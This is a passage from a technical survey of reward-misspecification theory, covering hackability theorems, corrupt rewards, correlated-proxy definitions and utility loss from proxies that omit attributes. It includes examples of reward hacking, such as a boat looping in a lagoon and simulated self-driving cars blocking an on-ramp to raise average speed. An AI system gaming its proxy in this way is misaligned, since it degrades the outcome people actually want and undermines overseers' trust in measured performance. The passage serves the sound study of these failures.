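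The majority vote works only if false readings depend on where the agent is, rather than on which state it asks about. If people everywhere have the same mistaken belief about a state, asking from more locations will only repeat the error. Everitt and colleagues suggest that human irrationality and misjudgement probably require different assumptions. The guaranteed learning time can also be very long, because it grows with the cube of the number of states and exponentially with the time needed to travel between them. For a railway with 20 switches, the cube alone is about 10¹⁸.

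If such information is unavailable, random choice can limit the damage. In the easy environments described above, suppose at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the agent picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least 0.97. Everitt and colleagues prove that its regret is then at most about 0.06 per step. The few corrupt states do little harm because the agent rarely picks one, whereas a maximizer may choose them directly.

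### How likely is a bad maximum?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the catastrophic proxies in their theorems may exist without being likely to result from training. They call their spike "not particularly natural" and expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned with human values. Calculating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce.

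One option is a distribution that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine-learning models favour them too. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The probability of a given proxy can be made arbitrarily high or low by choosing a suitable universal Turing machine, the mathematical version of a programming language. A useful estimate of that probability would therefore need evidence about which functions a particular training method favours, so it would depend on the learning algorithm.

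Two invented distributions show how much depends on this choice. In the four-state railway, suppose a fault replaces the score of one randomly chosen setting with a random number between 0 and 1. The crash setting gets the highest score only if the fault affects it and its new score is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. The expected goal value at the maximum is 0.83, close to the best possible value of 0.9.

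Now take the railway with 20 switches, suppose that no setting is worth more than 0.9, and let the fault replace one score in a thousand. The proxy is still 99.9% accurate, but about 105 of the million settings now have false scores above 0.9, and the maximum is almost certainly one of them. Because the faults are random, that setting is on average as good as one picked at random. The damage therefore depends on how bad a typical setting is. Maximizing the proxy merely wastes the optimizer's effort if most settings delay a train, but it probably causes a crash if most settings do.

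Marklund and colleagues' theorem has a similar structure. Their bound is on the expected goal score, so a few contrived proxies would not be enough to prove it. But the bound is large only if both an unrelated objective leads a capable agent to nearly worthless outcomes and the designer's information about one outcome does not carry over to others.

Everitt and colleagues' negative results, by contrast, concern the worst case. The agent that uses rewards as evidence does as well as possible on average over the environments it considers, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Its regret of 0.99 occurs in particular environments, which may be very improbable. Everitt and colleagues reply that worst cases deserve attention because the corrupt states in their examples are the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. The boat, for example, went to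 the lagoon and stayed there because training had rewarded it for doing so.

A test that only bounds how often a proxy is wrong cannot rule out bad maxima, even if they are improbable. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend limiting optimization pressure by design rather than relying on a test before deployment.

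## When two reward functions can disagree about policies (hackability theorems)

Training may stop before it reaches the proxy's maximum, so a designer may want more than a proxy that is safe at that maximum. Ideally, the proxy would be unhackable, meaning that no policy change that improves the proxy score could worsen performance on the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can make small adjustments to the probabilities of its actions, the only useful unhackable proxies rank all policies exactly as the goal does.

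### Returns as weighted visit counts

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose actions affect what happens next. A Markov decision process consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action;
- the probability of each starting state;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
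- a discount factor γ.

"Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

The discounted visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. The expected return of a policy π is then

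J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

The environment and the policy determine the visit counts, and the reward function determines their weights, so the return is linear in the visit counts. For any reward function, a policy whose visit counts lie halfway between those of two other policies has a return halfway between theirs.

Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states, which could be a kitchen and a bedroom. At each step, a robot either stays where it is or goes to the other room. It is equally likely to start in either room, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The reward is 0 for staying in the kitchen, 3 for leaving it, 1 for staying in the bedroom and 2 for leaving it.

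| Policy | Stays in kitchen | Leaves kitchen | Leaves bedroom | Stays in bedroom | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make for the kitchen | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Never move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Make for the bedroom | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The middle columns are visit counts, which add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2 in each row. Four policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but with these visit counts, reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

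### The same ranking of outcomes, a different ranking of policies

Write J_G for the return under the goal and J_M for the return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_G(π) > J_G(π′) and J_M(π) < J_M(π′)

A tie under either reward function does not count as a disagreement. A reward function is trivial on the policy set if every policy in it has the same return. A trivial proxy is therefore unhackable, but it is no use for training because it does not rank any policy above another. Two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they order its policies identically.

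Suppose an agent acts once and brings about one of three outcomes, A, B or C. These are worth 10, 6 and 0 under the goal and 10, 4 and 0 under the proxy, so both rank A above B and B above C.

| Policy | Expected goal | Expected proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 10 | 10 |
| B for certain | 6 | 4 |
| Even chance of A or C | 5 | 5 |
| C for certain | 0 | 0 |

Switching from B to the even chance raises the expected proxy from 4 to 5 and lowers the expected goal from 6 to 5, so the pair is hackable. Switching to any chance of A between 40% and 60% also raises the proxy and lowers the goal. Both reward functions have their maximum at A, though, so a pair can be hackable even when an optimizer that maximizes the proxy exactly also maximizes the goal.

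A plain-language summary of *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* contrasts this with ordinary functions of a number x. Tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is flat for negative x and rises for positive x. Some changes in x therefore affect tanh but not ReLU, but no change raises one and lowers the other. Reward functions cannot be related in this way because policies can involve chance, and the return of a gamble depends on both the order of the rewards and how far apart they are.

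For policies with memory, a short proof shows that no useful exceptions exist. Such a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one to the end. If goal and proxy are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. Coin tosses between these two can produce any expected return in between. Suppose a policy lies 60% of the way from worst to best by the goal but only 40% by the proxy, as B does. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies beats it by the proxy and loses to it by the goal, which would make the pair hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so both reward functions order all policies identically.

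A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, so it cannot remember an earlier random choice. In a hallway, an agent with memory can pick left or right at random once and keep going. A stationary agent that gives both directions positive probability has to pick again at every step, and it wanders back and forth. The main theorem covers stationary policies and therefore needs a different argument.

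### The main theorem

A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any such set, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must be equivalent. The proof has three steps:

1. Start from a policy inside the open set. It gives every action a positive probability in every state, so its visit counts determine it: the probability of action a in state s is F(s, a) divided by the total visit count of s. Small changes to the policy can then move the visit counts in every direction that the environment allows.
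2. Both returns are linear in the visit counts, so each has a single direction of steepest increase, which is the same everywhere. If these directions differ, some small movement raises one return and lowers the other, and the pair is hackable.
3. If the directions coincide, then J_M = aJ_G + b for some a > 0. This holds for all policies, including those far from the starting point, so both reward functions put them in the same order.

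In the one-step example, the visit counts are the probabilities of A, B and C. Taking one percentage point from B and dividing it equally between A and C raises the expected proxy by 0.01 and lowers the expected goal by 0.01. This holds for any policy that gives B a probability of at least 1%.

Equivalent reward functions can look quite different. Potential shaping, for example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount. In the two-room example, if Φ is 10 in the bedroom and 0 in the kitchen, the robot gains an extra 5 for entering the bedroom, loses 5 for each further step there, and loses 10 for leaving. Every policy's return falls by exactly 5.

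The theorem makes no assumption about how the environment works, and it still holds when bad policies are excluded. It applies to the set of all policies within any ε > 0 of the highest return, to those that choose one action in each state with a probability of at least, say, 99%, and to those sufficiently close to a given base policy. For example, a mixture of 98% A and 2% B has an expected goal of 9.92 and an expected proxy of 9.88, while a mixture of 99% A and 1% C has 9.90 for both. Even among policies this good, switching from the first mixture to the second raises the proxy and lowers the goal, though the goal falls by only 0.02.

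When all three rooms are equally valuable, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the cleaning robot's policies must be deterministic, but hackable if they can be random. For example, a robot that switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing, raises its proxy score from 0 to 0.5 and lowers its goal score from 1 to 0.5.

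### Finite sets and simplified rewards

Useful unhackable proxies exist for some finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues state that for any reward function and any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

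The proof gradually changes the reward function R into −R along a path that avoids trivial reward functions. By the end, every strict ranking between two policies has reversed, and two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. When two policies that R ranks strictly first become tied, no ranking has reversed yet. The reward function at that point is therefore unhackable with respect to R, but the tie means it is not equivalent to R.

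If the visit counts lie on one line, no such path exists. Suppose one policy always chooses A, another always chooses C, and a third chooses each with equal probability. The third policy's return is always halfway between the other two, so a reward function can rank the three policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The first tie on a path from R to −R is therefore between all three policies, which makes the reward function trivial. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, so the original condition was too weak. The original proof missed some trivial reward functions. A reward function is trivial if it gives all policies the same return, whatever that return is, and in the collinear case these functions separate R from −R.

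The corrected theorem still guarantees little of practical use. According to the summary of the paper, the unhackable proxy may be a slight perturbation of the goal, which would be no easier to write down.

A designer would prefer a proxy simpler than the goal. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification of a reward function as another reward function that reverses none of the original's strict rankings of policies, keeps every tie and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. If only the deterministic choices A, B and C are available, values of 10, 0 and 0 are a simplification of 10, 6 and 0, because B and C become tied and A still ranks first.

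Whether a non-trivial simplification exists depends on how many ties the goal has. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and let T be the number of independent directions between policies that tie. A simplification must leave the return unchanged in all T of these directions. A non-trivial one exists exactly when T ≤ D − 2, because otherwise the only reward functions that keep the ties are multiples of the original. For policies A, B and C, D is 2. If their values are 10, 6 and 0, there are no ties, so T is 0 and a non-trivial simplification exists. If their values are 10, 0 and 0, two policies tie, so T is 1 and no further non-trivial simplification is possible.

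The paper's condition counts independent visit-count vectors when it should count independent directions between them, so it wrongly allows a non-trivial simplification for two policies with different returns. The corollary that a simplification exists whenever all returns differ needs the same correction. It must also require that the visit counts do not lie on one line.

Even when simplifications exist, they may not be the ones a designer has in mind. Suppose the rewards for the two-room robot rank "make for the kitchen" lowest, followed by "never move", "make for the bedroom" and "always switch". The rewards in the table above simplify this order by making the lowest two equal. No reward function makes only the middle two equal while keeping the rest of the order. In the cleaning example, suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter as long as the other two rooms are clean.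 The reward for the attic must then be 0, so the attic doesn't matter when the other rooms are dirty either.

Rounding rewards can also make a proxy hackable. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable for deterministic policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

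### When the model of the world is wrong

An agent can also go wrong with the correct reward function if it plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by analogy with hackability. A transition model gives the probability of each next state. Two transition models are exploitable if, with the same reward function, some policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second. For example, a delivery robot's simulator might omit the traffic on a bridge, so the route over the bridge is faster than another route in the simulator but slower in the city.

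The proof for reward functions does not carry over to transition models. It relies on the fact that, in one environment, a policy's returns under two reward functions are both linear in the same visit counts. Under two transition models, the same policy has two different sets of visit counts.

The new proof therefore works with the action probabilities. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in these probabilities, so it has a direction of steepest increase at every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. If the directions for the two models differ anywhere in an open set of policies, a small step raises one return and lowers the other. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree everywhere, because the values of such a ratio in a small region determine it completely, and the two models then order all policies identically. On any set containing an open set,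 two non-trivial transition models are either equivalent or exploitable. The argument covers any two returns of this form, so the hackability theorem is a special case.

The finite-set theorem has no counterpart for transition models. Its proof turns a reward function into its negative, which is impossible for a transition model because probabilities cannot be negative. A counterexample in the paper has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. The agent is equally likely to start in either state and has three available policies, which take the action that earns 1 in both states, in only one state, or in neither. The second policy ranks strictly between the other two under every possible transition model, so all models are equivalent and no pair is both unexploitable and non-equivalent. This poses no safety problem, since an agent choosing among these three policies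 would rank them correctly with any model. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies do allow unexploitable models that are not equivalent.

The definition ignores the size of the disagreement, so the paper adds a weaker one. Two models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, each model favours a different policy by more than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. Total variation distance is the most by which two distributions can differ in the probability of any event. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps for γ = 0.9. No policies can make the two models ε-exploitable if the horizon is at most

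H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The proof starts from a known bound on how much the return of a single policy can differ between the models. For a horizon of h, it is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

If the models were ε-exploitable, adding the two disagreements would give 2B > 2ε, which is impossible when B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula. The limit is tight, as the paper shows with an example in which one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, the other makes it leave permanently with probability δ, and the two models assign these effects to opposite actions.

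With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it only to 101 steps, because errors accumulate as the agent plans further ahead. A fixed tolerance also becomes stricter relative to the highest possible return, h, as the horizon grows. If the tolerance is instead 10% of h, the safe horizon is about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001, so it grows almost in proportion to 1/δ.

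The definition of ε-exploitability alone allows a large real loss, as long as the gain in the model is at most ε. Within the safe horizon, the bound B rules this out. Each policy's return in the model is within ε of its real return, so switching to a policy that does better in the model can lose at most 2ε in reality. This holds for any optimizer, and it has the same form as the guarantee for a proxy that is within ε of the goal for every option.

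### Does a hackable proxy do harm?

Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable is little help in judging how dangerous it is. In the one-step example, a proxy that values B at 5.99 instead of 4 is still hackable, but switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy can lower the expected goal by at most 0.01, compared with 2 for the original proxy. The loss is also limited near the maximum, because any policy whose expected proxy is within ε of 10 also has an expected goal within ε of 10.

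Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They suggest ignoring cases in which the goal score changes by less than some threshold, or weighting cases by the probability that an optimizer would encounter them. They also see a problem with the definition's symmetry, because a policy with a high goal score and a low proxy score makes a pair hackable even if no learner would ever find that policy. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change along the way, so there is little risk that it will abandon that solution to improve its dishwashing. Simple behaviour with a high goal score and a low proxy score is more worrying. A learner may find such behaviour early in training, leading the designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon the behaviour as the proxy score rises.

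These limits weaken Skalse and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to broad human values, and that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claims about hackability, but safety also depends on the size of the losses and on which switches between policies an optimizer makes.

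Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this for policy gradient, the usual way of training language models with rewards. It repeatedly changes the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. In the simplest version of their model, each possible output has a score, and a higher score gives it a higher probability. The score of output y rises at the rate

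π(y) × (R(y) − J(π))

where π(y) is the output's current probability. A rare output therefore gains slowly, however good it is.

Because of this, an error in the proxy can even help. Suppose a policy starts with a 1% chance of A, 50% of B and 49% of C. Its expected return under the goal is 3.1, so training on the goal itself raises B's score at a rate of 0.5 × 2.9 = 1.45 and A's at only 0.07. The policy moves towards B and takes a long time to leave it. If a proxy wrongly values B at 0, B's score falls while A's rises at a rate of 0.10, and the policy reaches A sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can delay training for an arbitrarily long time in this way.

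They also prove that errors on improbable outputs barely affect training, but only if those outputs are extremely rare. The maximum probability allowed shrinks exponentially with training time, by a factor of at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) per unit of time when the longest vector describing an output has length 1. The proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward-model quality that accounted for these effects typically predicted performance after training better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

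### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that doesn't classify almost every proxy as hackable. They argue that the definition should exclude reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and specify how bad the result must be to count as hacking. They use a base policy, such as typical human driving, for both.

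A proxy is a reward function whose correlation r with the goal's reward function is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower goal return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if some policy with the highest possible proxy return has a lower goal return than the base policy.

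| Case | Correlation under the base policy | Hackable by some switch (Skalse and colleagues) | Hackable by correlation (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, equally likely at first | 0.97 | Yes | No |
| Schools, of which 1% alter answer sheets | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy equal to minus the goal | −1 | Yes | Not a proxy |

In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a simulated highway. The goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher average speed is correlated with lower commuting time. But a policy that maximizes average speed uses the self-driving cars to block an on-ramp, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. The goal score fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. They found the same pattern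 in simulations of pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment, in a small gridworld, and in a language model trained on a learned reward. In each case, the proxy was positively correlated with the goal, but optimizing it lowered the goal score below the base policy's. The definition also yields lower bounds on the goal return of policies that stay close to the base policy.

A correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy does not constrain how they relate in states that policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage, because real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in unusual situations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that intensive optimization may lead an agent into those situations. They found that the worst reward function consistent with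 a given correlation can assign arbitrarily low reward to states the base policy never visits.

The definition of a hackable proxy also assumes that the learner fully maximizes the proxy (the argmax idealization), and a learner that stops early can do worse than the definition suggests. Suppose the base policy chooses B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.92, and the proxy is not hackable because its maximum is at A. But a learner that stops at a policy choosing A and C 50% of the time each has raised the expected proxy from 4.02 to 5 and lowered the expected goal from 5.98 to 5. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the proxy is not hackable.

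The two definitions nearly coincide if the set of policies contains only the base policy and a policy that is optimal for the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this small set to obtain a guarantee. Its method collects preferences between the behaviour of the two policies and corrects the proxy where it conflicts with them. Suppose the preferences are free of error and cover every relevant comparison, and the corrected proxy fits them all. Then, once the policy that is optimal for the corrected proxy stops changing, it is at least as good as the base policy by the goal. The proxy is then unhackable by both definitions, but only relative to these two policies, and real training can move on to others. In the insulin simulation, optimizing the repaired reward for longer than the repair process had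 done eventually made performance worse.

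## Utility loss when the objective leaves things out

A proxy can measure some things accurately and still omit others that matter. A test of reading and arithmetic doesn't cover music, sleep or friendship, so a ministry that rewards schools only for test scores gives them a reason to cut all three. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when such an omission is certain to leave people worse off, whatever steps the optimizer takes.

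### Attributes and a shared budget

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number is the level of one attribute that people care about. The model has five parts:

- The goal G(s) is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- The resource constraint is C(s) ≤ 0. The function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up resources.
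- Each attribute has a lower bound bᵢ. A state is feasible if it respects the constraint and all the lower bounds.
- The proxy M depends on only some of the attributes, and it is continuous and rises with each of them. The others are the unmentioned attributes.
- The optimizer is the black-box robot described earlier, which brings the proxy to its highest feasible value or ever closer to it.

Economists have a related model, in which a worker divides effort between measured and unmeasured tasks.

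### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Suppose the robot's path settles down to a state s*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every unmentioned attribute is then at its lower bound. Assume the opposite, that some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound in s*:

1. Lower attribute k slightly. This frees some resources, because C rises with every attribute. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on k.
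2. Spend the freed resources on a small increase in some attribute j that the proxy does mention. Since C is continuous, a small enough increase is feasible.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than s*. But the proxy approaches its highest feasible value along the path, so s* must already have that value, which is a contradiction.

The argument applies to every state with the highest proxy score. So if the feasible set is bounded and the proxy score converges to its maximum, the attributes the proxy leaves out approach their lower bounds, even if the robot keeps moving between states that score equally well on the proxy.

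A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the assumptions about strict increase "are doing a lot of work". The most important is the assumption about C, which implies that every unmentioned attribute uses something that the proxy could use instead. The theorem therefore covers only attributes that compete with the proxy, and sleep may not be one of them. If tired pupils score badly, cutting their sleep makes high scores harder to reach, and a ministry that maximized test scores perfectly would protect sleep even though its objective doesn't mention it.

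### The recommender, worked through

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with the recommendation system described earlier. Its designer cares about ad revenue r, engagement quality q, content diversity d and community well-being w. The goal is r + q + d + w, the constraint is

r² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100

and the proxy is r + q. The attributes must not be negative here. Below zero, a fall in an attribute would increase its square and use up resources, which contradicts the assumption about C.

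The best state has 5 of everything and a goal score of 20. The proxy is highest when r and q are both √50, or 7.07, and the other two are zero, for a goal score of 14.1. That is an improvement for a system that starts with 3 of everything, worth 12, but a loss for one that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), worth 16. The table shows one possible path from the second start, in which the robot first uses up spare resources and then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

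| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7, 3.7, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On this path, the goal stays above its starting value until the proxy reaches 99% of its maximum, so a robot that stopped at 90% would leave the designer better off than before. Other paths can do damage sooner, since the model allows the robot to destroy diversity on the first day and raise revenue later.

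### The compactness theorem

In the recommender the damage is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. The paper's main theorem concerns unlimited damage. Its condition is that, for every number u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and G(s) ≥ u

is compact, which for sets of this kind means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or arrive somewhere worth less than u. The condition ignores the lower bounds.

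The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimizing the proxy brings the goal to u or below whenever bₖ < B. If the proxy converges to its highest value, the goal stays low. If the proxy only returns repeatedly to near that value, the goal may rise again in between.

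Because u comes before B, the theorem does not imply that optimization in a given world drives the goal below every level. With fixed lower bounds, the goal can never be worse than it is when all the attributes are at their minimum. Guaranteeing a worse result requires a world in which attribute k can fall further.

The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the earlier swap. If the set of states worth at least u is compact, attribute k has a lowest value B within it. Suppose that k's lower bound, bₖ, is less than B. Among the feasible states worth at least u, take the one with the highest proxy score. Attribute k is above bₖ there, so the robot can lower k a little, raise a mentioned attribute, and get a higher proxy score. The highest feasible proxy score is therefore higher than that of any feasible state worth at least u, so a robot that gets close enough to it must be in a state worth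 less than u. The same B works for every proxy that omits k.

For the other direction, suppose the set is not compact for some u. Then some attribute can rise or fall without limit while the goal stays at u or above. If an attribute can rise without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use that attribute alone as the proxy and construct a path that keeps returning to states worth at least u. If an attribute can fall without limit, their proxy consists of all the other attributes.

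These paths ignore the lower bounds, so this half of the theorem needs a qualification. Suppose there are three attributes with

x + ln(eʸ + eᶻ) ≤ 0

and the goal is 3x + y + z. If y and z both fall by one, x can rise by one and the goal gains one. This can continue for ever, so the condition fails. But if z cannot fall below 0, x cannot rise above 0, and a robot that maximizes x while y sinks lowers the goal without limit. When the other lower bounds stay fixed, harm can be certain without compactness.

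Diminishing returns are one reason to expect the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂G/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much the goal rises per unit of resources spent on that attribute. Compactness follows if the goal and the cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount.

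### When does the goal end below where it started?

The philosopher Sven Neth doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. Neth's example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) has two nonnegative attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The goal is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing the proxy instead gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so x + y is only about 4.25.

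| Start | Goal at start | Goal at the end if y ≥ 0 | Goal at the end if y ≥ −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 3.29 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 3.29 |

The compactness condition holds throughout, yet starting from (2, 2), optimizing the proxy improves things slightly as long as beauty cannot be negative. Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us." Here, the number B for a goal of 4 is about −0.26. If beauty can fall below that, maximizing happiness leaves utility below 4 from any starting point. The theorem holds here, but a designer who doesn't know how low beauty can go cannot use it to predict whether the optimizer will do harm.

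Neth also objects that compactness excludes every goal with a limit to how bad things can get. If G is never below some number u, then every state that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 is worth at least u, and this set is unbounded because attributes can fall for ever. But a bound on how bad things can get does not prevent a proxy from failing. Neth replaces the goal x + y with

1/(1 + e^(−(x + y)))

which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same way. The best state is the same as before, and the proxy still leads to the corner.

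This objection is easier to answer than the first, because the proof that compactness leads to harm deals with one level u at a time. For Neth's bounded goal, the set of states worth at least u is compact for every u above 0. The same argument therefore shows that the goal's value ends up below any given positive level if beauty can fall far enough. Only the claim of unlimited loss fails, because a bounded goal cannot have unlimited loss.

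The theorem also doesn't show how quickly any of this happens. Neth points out that any result about speed would require stronger assumptions about the robot's path.

Neth proposes two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one unmentioned attribute be above its minimum in every feasible state where the goal is highest. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy cannot produce the best state, because it drives all the unmentioned attributes to their minimum. The condition holds in the example, where the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. But it implies only that the result falls short of the best state, and starting from (2, 2) the result is still an improvement.

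Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy must then lead to a state worse than the starting one. The condition holds at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and it fails at (2, 2). Neth's everyday example is a university department that counts publications. If its papers have some significance now, and no number of insignificant papers would be as good as its current output, then maximizing the count will eventually make its research worse than it is now.

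Both conditions depend on less information about the goal than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states compare with the starting state. Neth's bounded goal therefore causes no difficulty for either.

Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. The recommender that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) does not satisfy it. With well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77 each, the goal's value is 17.3, which is higher than the initial 16. The same is true with diversity at zero instead. Optimization still lowers the value to 14.1 because the proxy pushes both attributes to zero, while the condition applies to each attribute separately.

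When the feasible set is bounded, whether a loss can be avoided depends on the best feasible state in which all the unmentioned attributes are at their minimum. If the starting state is better than this state, optimizing any proxy based only on the other attributes ends in a loss. Otherwise, the goal itself, with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their lowest values, is a proxy that avoids a loss. For the recommender, this state has utility 14.1 and the starting state has utility 16, so a loss is certain.

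Neth defines two kinds of loss to decide whether a better measure is worth its cost. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible goal score minus the goal score that results from using the proxy. In the example with happiness and beauty, it is 2.40. Actual proxy loss is the starting goal score minus the score that results from using the proxy. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 when starting from (2, 2). Measuring everything and maximizing the goal directly is worthwhile if it costs less than the ideal proxy loss, even when the proxy would improve on the starting score.

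### Proxies that mention everything

A designer who listed every attribute could still get their relative importance wrong. Cross and colleagues call a function a tradeoff proxy if it is continuous and increases with every attribute that the goal depends on. It may differ from the goal only in how much of one attribute offsets a loss of another.

Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Suppose the feasible set is bounded and η is any level below the highest goal value. Then the frontier contains a state with goal value η or less if and only if there is a tradeoff proxy that brings the expected goal value to η or below for every optimizer that meets their definition and every base distribution.

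Such a state is necessary because any state that maximizes a tradeoff proxy must be on the frontier, and a possible optimizer moves to that state, so the state's value must be η or less. If the state were not on the frontier, some attribute could rise without lowering the others, and the proxy would rise too.

In the other half of the proof, Cross and colleagues start from a frontier state s* and construct a proxy that leads there. No feasible state improves on s* in one attribute without being worse in another. They can therefore draw a surface that touches the feasible set only at s*, and on which no point is better than another in every attribute. The proxy is a continuous, increasing function that is constant on this surface and lower everywhere else in the feasible set.

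For the recommender, the worst frontier states have 10 of one attribute and none of the others, so the goal can fall to 10. One proxy that leads there is

M = r + (q² + d² + w²)/40

One proxy rises with all four attributes but is highest at (10, 0, 0, 0). The proxy that omitted two attributes ended at a utility of 14.1, so a proxy that includes every attribute can lead to lower utility than one that leaves some out.

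Ordinary mistakes in the weights do much less damage in this example. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum in which revenue counts several times as much as each other attribute:

| Weight on revenue | Goal at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20 |
| 2 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 12.8 |

Doubling the weight reduces utility by about 5%, and the weight must reach about 6.5 before the loss matches that from omitting diversity and well-being. This follows from the shape of the feasible set. Each further unit of revenue uses more resources than the last, so even a badly weighted proxy leaves some resources for the other attributes.

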